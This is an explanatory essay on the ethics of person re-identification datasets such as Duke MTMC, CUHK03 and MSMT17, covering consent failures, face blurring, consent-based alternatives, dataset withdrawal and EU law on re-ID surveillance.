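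Murgia's report, written with Harvey's help, brought the dataset to wider attention on 19 April 2019. Ergys Ristani, one of its creators, told her that a review board had approved the work, that the team had put up posters around the filming area, and that no students had asked to be left out. Murgia noted that viewers can't tell from the footage whether the students had seen the posters or knew about the cameras.

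Press coverage prompted the review board to investigate, and Duke took the website down on 25 April. The board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only with researchers who asked for it, but the team had filmed outdoors and put everything online.

Tomasi apologised that June in a letter to the student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle, titled *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He accepted full responsibility for both departures from the board's guidance and wrote that he had failed to consult the board at critical points. But he denied that his work was facial recognition, writing that his lab studied "the motion of objects in video, whether they are people, cars, fish".

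That correction is fair about his own research, since multi-camera tracking and facial recognition are different tasks and the newspaper had blurred the distinction. It matters less for the people filmed, because others can use a public dataset for purposes its makers never pursued. According to *Duke MTMC Dataset*, other researchers used the footage in QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for low-resolution face recognition. SeeQuestor, a supplier to police forces, partly funded that work. The Duke dataset's creators had themselves proposed, in a 2017 paper, analysing crowds and social gatherings "for surveillance and security applications".

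The posters are the best evidence that the researchers tried to inform people. The posters described the project and gave an email address and phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased. None of the about 2,000 people made a request, but this is weak evidence that they agreed, since few of them may have noticed the posters. The Duke Chronicle's *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019) reported that Tomasi did not mention consent forms and that the newspaper could not obtain a picture of the posters.

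It could not find a list of the people filmed either, and such a list may never have existed, because tracking doesn't require names. Numbered identities, which CUHK03 and MSMT17 also use, protect people from being looked up by name, but they also make it hard for people to find out whether they are in a dataset and ask to be removed.

Duke never conceded that the filming was illegal. Schoenfeld argued that outdoor areas of the campus are public spaces, where anyone may end up in a photograph or on a security camera. A University of Colorado professor who had photographed students for another dataset, using a long-range camera without their knowledge, similarly told Murgia that Colorado law did not require their permission as long as he didn't know who they were. Both arguments concern American law and don't apply in Hong Kong or mainland China. They also don't address the ethical objection.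 Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the use of such images a question "of morals and ethics" and not of legality in *Who's using your face?*, The Irish Times' reprint of Murgia's report.

### Why the scrutiny fell on Duke

Exposing.ai has not published a comparable investigation of CUHK03 or MSMT17. Neither appears on its dataset list as stored in September 2026, though the list includes Duke MTMC and two other collections of pedestrian footage, QMUL GRID and WILDTRACK.

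GRID and WILDTRACK are similar cases to Duke. According to Harvey, GRID shows commuters on the London Underground, and the UK Ministry of Defence released it for developing tracking technology. Researchers filmed WILDTRACK with seven cameras outside the main building of ETH Zurich. They too put up signs, and one student gave a camera the middle finger in response. Researchers in China and the UK later used the footage in a paper on drone surveillance.

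The project's history partly explains the unevenness. *About*, Harvey's description of Exposing.ai, traces the project to an investigation of facial recognition and the Flickr photographs used to train it. Re-ID datasets were never its main subject. Duke MTMC was also unusually prominent. Murgia called it one of the most popular training sets for pedestrian recognition, and Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations* reports a similar judgement by Harvey.

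Neither reason suggests that CUHK03 and MSMT17 had better consent procedures. Re-ID papers usually report results on several datasets, so some of the companies that used Duke MTMC probably also used CUHK03 or MSMT17, even though neither is on the list. Confirming this would take the same paper-by-paper reading that Harvey's project did for Duke MTMC.

### "Publicly available" as a defence

Researchers who use these datasets usually did not collect them and have no way to contact the people in them. In a supplement to their September 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues write that their method raises no ethical or regulatory concerns because all their experiments use an existing benchmark whose datasets are public and "have been widely used in major conferences". They conclude that their use of the data complies with standard research norms.

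This describes the norms accurately. Reusing old data also has some merit, because it doesn't require filming anyone new, and one more experiment on images that thousands of researchers already have adds little to the exposure of the people in them. Some researchers make the broader argument that if universities could not share images, only companies with billions of user photographs could do this work. Karl Ricanek, who built two public face datasets at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, told Murgia that he worried more about Google and Facebook than about governments.

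Public availability doesn't show that the people filmed consented, because a dataset's makers can release it without asking them. Duke MTMC was also public and widely used, and putting it online was one of the two breaches for which Tomasi apologised. Wide use doesn't show consent either, because each paper can cite earlier ones as proof that a dataset is acceptable without anyone having to check how its makers collected it.

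The statement is also wrong about the experiments in its own supplement. The benchmark it refers to consists of Market-1501, MSMT17, CUHK03 and two datasets of people who change clothes, but the supplement also reports results on DukeMTMC, seven years after the university withdrew it. In the main paper, Xu and colleagues cite growing concern about data privacy as one reason for the interest in re-ID methods that don't store old training images. They therefore accept that pictures of pedestrians can be sensitive when a re-ID system keeps them, but they don't apply the same concern to the datasets they train on.

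## Would blurring faces, asking consent or withdrawing the datasets make a difference?

Each of these remedies would give the people filmed some protection, but none would do much to limit surveillance. A remedy protects people in a dataset if it stops strangers from recognising them or using their pictures without permission. It limits surveillance only if it makes re-ID software harder to build or less accurate.

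### Blurring faces

Re-ID relies mostly on clothes and body shape, so hiding faces should cost little accuracy. A team at Dublin City University tested this on five datasets, including CUHK03. Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues, in *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, ran a face detector over the images and blurred every face it found. They then compared six re-ID networks under three conditions:

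| Training images | Test images | Average mAP | Average rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 58.07% | 66.69% |
| Original | Blurred | 56.68% | 65.45% |
| Blurred | Blurred | 57.44% | 66.25% |

The plain mean of the individual mAP scores they list is about five points lower in each row, but the differences between rows are nearly the same.

On CUHK03, five of the six networks lost between 0.9 and 3.2 points of mAP when only the test images had blurred faces. After retraining on blurred images, four of those five came within 0.3 points of their original scores, and the fifth was 1.5 points short. The sixth network's reported gain of 9.5 points from blurring only the test images is probably a misprint.

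Stronger methods of hiding faces reduce accuracy little more than blurring does. On Market-1501, the best network scored 94.1% mAP on the original images and 93.8% when trained and tested on images with the faces blacked out. A dataset's makers could therefore remove faces completely instead of relying on a blur that somebody might partly reverse.

Blurring faces would give the people filmed some real protection, because a face is the easiest way to get from a picture to a name. Researchers put footage from Duke into a face recognition dataset, for example, and blurred footage would have been of little use to them. But the detector used to find faces misses some. Dietlmeier and colleagues counted fewer than 20 misses in the first 1,000 CUHK03 images, or up to about 560 in all 28,000 at the same rate. On Market-1501, DukeMTMC-reID and Airport, it missed roughly one face in ten. Blurring also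 wouldn't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

Blurring faces also leaves the rest of the body recognisable. The Dublin team concludes that blurring can "safely" anonymise a dataset, but Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, cite the same experiment as evidence that hiding faces gives minimal protection against re-ID. The second reading fits the results better, because if a network can match blurred pictures of a person almost as well as clear ones, somebody with another photograph of that person in the same clothes could probably find them in the dataset. Blurring doesn't hide which groups a person belongs to, either. *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery* (2025) describes a test on about 25 million New York dashcam images in which researchers could easily infer pedestrians' membership of sensitive groups, even though the images had been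 obscured.

The Dublin results mean that blurring faces makes almost no difference to surveillance, because developers can train on blurred images and get nearly the same matching ability. Dietlmeier and colleagues present this as an advantage, since it may allow the release of richer datasets that privacy concerns would otherwise block. Blurring could therefore increase the supply of re-ID training data.

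### Asking for consent

Several teams have built re-ID datasets from people who agreed to take part. For *MEVID*, Davila, Du and colleagues used video of hired actors at a rented site with controlled access. All the actors had signed consent forms approved by an ethics board. For *MTMMC*, Woo, Park and colleagues (2024) paid 623 actors to move around a campus and a factory and obtained data release agreements from them. For ROSE Lab's *NTU-Outdoor-38 Person ReID Dataset*, participants at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore accepted a privacy policy in a mobile app and agreed to academic use of their images. The lab also blurred their faces.

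| Dataset | Size | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| MEVID | 158 people in 598 outfits | 33 views |
| MTMMC | 623 actors and 107 other people | 16 |
| NTU-Outdoor-38 | 549 "appearances", 48,347 images | 38 |

All three contain far fewer people than MSMT17, which has 4,101. MTMMC lists 3,669 identities, but the actors changed clothes for each of its 25 scenarios and the annotators numbered people separately in each one, so one actor can count as several identities.

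Having fewer people need not make a dataset less useful for training. Woo and colleagues trained the same network once on MSMT17 and once on MTMMC, then tested each version on Market-1501. The MTMMC version did slightly better, with 35.4% mAP against 34.2%. The comparison covers only one network and one test set, but it is some evidence that good training data doesn't require filming people without asking them.

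Consent is also hard to obtain from everybody who walks into view. The 107 other people in MTMMC weren't actors, and the team blurred their faces but kept the labels that link images of the same person across cameras. The Dublin results show that people like these are still easy to track after blurring. MEVID was filmed at a closed site, which avoids the consent problem but means the scenes are staged.

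Consent-based datasets have joined the older benchmarks without replacing them. *Colors See Colors Ignore* (Pathak, 2025) tests a method on MEVID and three other datasets. The University of Alicante's ethics committee approved another consent-based dataset, *CHIRLA* (2025). But CUHK03 and MSMT17 remain in regular use. One of the test sets in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) is DeepChange, which comes from 17 outdoor cameras of a real surveillance system. Pretraining data is moving even further from consent. According to *IUST_PersonReId* (2024), LUPerson-NL, the pretraining collection of Fu and colleagues, has 430,000 identities, which is too many people to realistically ask for permission.

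Asking for consent removes the objection that researchers used people's images without permission, but it doesn't change what the software is for. Davila and colleagues built MEVID to reflect searches in real surveillance video. Woo and colleagues stress the value of MTMMC for "tracking and surveillance applications", and ROSE Lab made its dataset with Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency. If consent-based datasets train re-ID networks as well as the older ones do, they are just as useful for surveillance.

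### Withdrawing the datasets

Duke University took its dataset offline in April 2019, but researchers still use it. *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Zhou and Chen, November 2026) reports experiments on DukeMTMC-reID, Market-1501 and MSMT17 and calls all three "widely used". *AIDA-ReID* (Iqbal, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also names DukeMTMC-reID as a benchmark. We can't tell from these papers how much more researchers would have used the data if Duke had left it online.

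MSMT17 had quietly disappeared from its original website by 2022 "for unknown reasons", according to *Dynamic Template Initialization for Part-Aware Person Re-ID* (2022). The paper deliberately uses neither MSMT17 nor the Duke data, although it describes the lack of training data as a significant limitation. Removal from a website therefore influences some researchers, but it didn't stop the field as a whole from using MSMT17, which was still a standard training and test set in 2026.

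Withdrawal has so little effect because researchers keep their copies and can pass them on. It also doesn't affect networks already trained on the data. *UniHCP* (2023) describes a model for several tasks that involve images of people, trained on CUHK03, MSMT17 and other datasets. The paper cites the risk that the model could reveal identities without consent as the reason for releasing it case by case, only to people who sign an agreement to use it for research, and without one of the components it uses for re-ID. This makes misuse of that model harder, but anybody who has the datasets can train another.

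There is still a case for withdrawing a dataset whose makers never obtained consent, because doing so benefits the people filmed even if the software stays just as capable. Withdrawal ends the official distribution of their images and removes the excuse that the data is publicly available.

### Is the training data useful for tracking?

Some defenders of re-ID datasets argue that models trained on them are useful in real surveillance. Pranav A tested that claim in a University of Hamburg project for AIES 2026, a conference on AI and ethics. *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets* (Wrobel, 2026) reports that training on re-ID data did not improve tracking over a general-purpose encoder. This held for eight network architectures on three pedestrian-tracking benchmarks, and combining five re-ID datasets into one training set made no difference. The paper concludes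 that such datasets should not be built, because they offer no benefit to weigh against the violation of consent. Wrobel doesn't name the five datasets, so it is unclear whether they included CUHK03 or MSMT17.

The result weakens the case for these datasets, but the conclusion goes too far, because tracking isn't the only use of re-ID. Someone with a still picture of a person may want to search stored images from many cameras, and re-ID training helps a great deal with that. In the nine-dataset comparison described earlier, a re-ID model trained on MSMT17 did far better on CUHK03 than a general-purpose encoder.

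Tracking is also a rather insensitive test of how well a network recognises people, because a tracker can often follow somebody from one frame to the next by position and movement alone. *Does Appearance Help?* (Borges, Garrote and Nunes, 2026) studied this with data from a vehicle's camera and laser scanner. Simply combining appearance and movement into one score made tracking worse, but appearance helped when used only for people the tracker had failed to match by position, for example after something had blocked the view. A better re-ID network might therefore barely change an overall tracking score and still matter when the tracker loses someone. This study concerned robots, though, and matching between distant cameras provides much less movement information.

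The datasets are also useful for testing. The Dublin team needed CUHK03 to measure what blurring achieves, and Nguyen and colleagues used it to show that software can acquire re-ID abilities its makers didn't intend. A consent-based dataset could serve the same purpose, so this use doesn't justify filming more people without asking.

The ethical objection doesn't depend on the Hamburg result. Even if re-ID data had improved tracking, that would not have shown that the people filmed had consented, and many critics would have counted better surveillance as a further harm.

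The project also found that clothing colour was far easier to recover from the trained networks' output than identity was, and that different people wearing the same colour produced three to five times as many false matches. Wrobel calls colour a "shortcut". It is a sensible cue over a few minutes, and *In PRAISE of Attributes* (2026) describes the colour of upper-body clothing as often the most visible sign of identity in the short term. But it makes errors more likely for anyone in a uniform or a common black coat, and an innocent passer-by can end up near the top of a search for someone else.

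Reliance on clothing also limits searches over longer periods. The ReID-R system of Zhang and colleagues scores 92.5% mAP on Market-1501 but 46.2% on PRCC, a dataset of people who change clothes. The PRCC score was the best in their comparison. Pathak tries to make networks ignore colour by training them to learn it explicitly and separate it from identity. This raised rank-1 accuracy by only 1.0% to 5.0% on four datasets with clothing changes, so the problem remains largely unsolved.

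### Matching people without pictures of people

Nguyen and colleagues show that software can learn part of the ability to match people by training on other objects, so withdrawing re-ID datasets would limit surveillance less than if software depended on them. They studied instance search, the task of finding every appearance of a particular object, such as a certain car, in a collection of video. Police can use it to search surveillance footage for an item without watching all of it.

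The researchers made two training sets from YouTube-VIS, a dataset of objects in online videos. One contained 1,792 people along with other objects, and the other contained no people. They gave each set about 93,000 images so that the amount of data would not explain a difference in results. They then trained networks to match images of the same object, much as re-ID networks learn to match people, and tested them on people. For CUHK03 they used the newer protocol and removed the backgrounds from the images.

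| CLIP model, tested on CUHK03 with hand-drawn boxes | mAP |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 22.9% |
| Pretrained, then trained on objects and people | 34.7% |
| Pretrained, then trained on objects without people | 33.8% |
| Trained from scratch on objects without people | 19.6% |

Removing the people from the training set lowered the score by only 0.9 points, and the scores of three other networks by 2.0 to 3.7 points. The 33.8% figure needs some care because CLIP had already learned from captioned images that almost certainly included people. The cleanest evidence is the 19.6% from the network trained from scratch, which could match people to some extent even though no person had been marked out in its training images. Learning to tell one car or dog from another apparently trains a network to detect colours, patterns and shapes that also distinguish people.

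A score of 33.8% is well below those of dedicated systems such as Zhang and colleagues' ReID-R, which reaches 85.6% on CUHK03, but it is comparable to those of older re-ID networks. On the automatically detected boxes, CLIP trained without people scored 32.8%, while HACNN, a 2018 re-ID network, scored 32.6% in the Dublin tests after training on CUHK03 itself. The comparison is only rough, because CLIP is a much stronger starting point than HACNN had and removing the backgrounds may have helped.

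Nguyen and colleagues also tested two safeguards for organisations that want to search for objects but not people. One is to run a detector over the video and leave everything it classifies as a person out of the search index. The other, called confusion loss, changes the training so that the network produces dissimilar lists of numbers for images of people:

$$L_{conf} = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(1+\sum_{(i,j)\in P_f} e^{\gamma(s_{ij}-m_f)}\right)$$

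Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity the network assigns to two images of people, and $P_f$ contains all pairs whose similarity exceeds the threshold $m_f$. Training pushes these pairs apart, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly training concentrates on the most similar pairs. Awkwardly, the network must train on pictures of people to learn not to match them.

| Safeguard | People, CUHK03 | People, YouTube-VIS | Other objects, YouTube-VIS |
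|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| People left out of the index | 0.9% | 4.4% | 89.0% |
| Confusion loss | 0.6% | 10.6% | 82.8% |
| Both | 0.2% | 1.7% | 82.0% |

Leaving people out of the index works well and barely affects object search, but it depends on the detector. Anyone the detector mislabels stays searchable, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that such errors may affect some demographic groups more than others. Users can partly get around confusion loss by searching for something that doesn't look like a person. When the researchers searched CUHK03 with a cropped part of each body instead of the whole person, mAP rose from 0.6% to 6.1%, and with only the person's bag it was 4.1%, though both scores are still low.

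Both safeguards help an organisation that wants to avoid tracking people, but one that wants to track them can leave the safeguards out. It could train a general model further on its own footage, without using CUHK03 or MSMT17. Withdrawing the two datasets would therefore respect the people in them but probably do little to limit surveillance. It would mostly inconvenience researchers and small developers, who have no camera network of their own.

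Limiting surveillance depends more on rules about use, and in Europe those rules have a gap. Nguyen and colleagues argue that data protection law applies whenever police run a re-ID search on video of people, whatever data the model was trained on. But in their view re-ID probably doesn't count as biometric identification under EU law, because clothes, bags and body shape are neither stable nor unique to one person. A system that singles people out by these features may therefore fall outside the strict rules that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk biometric systems.
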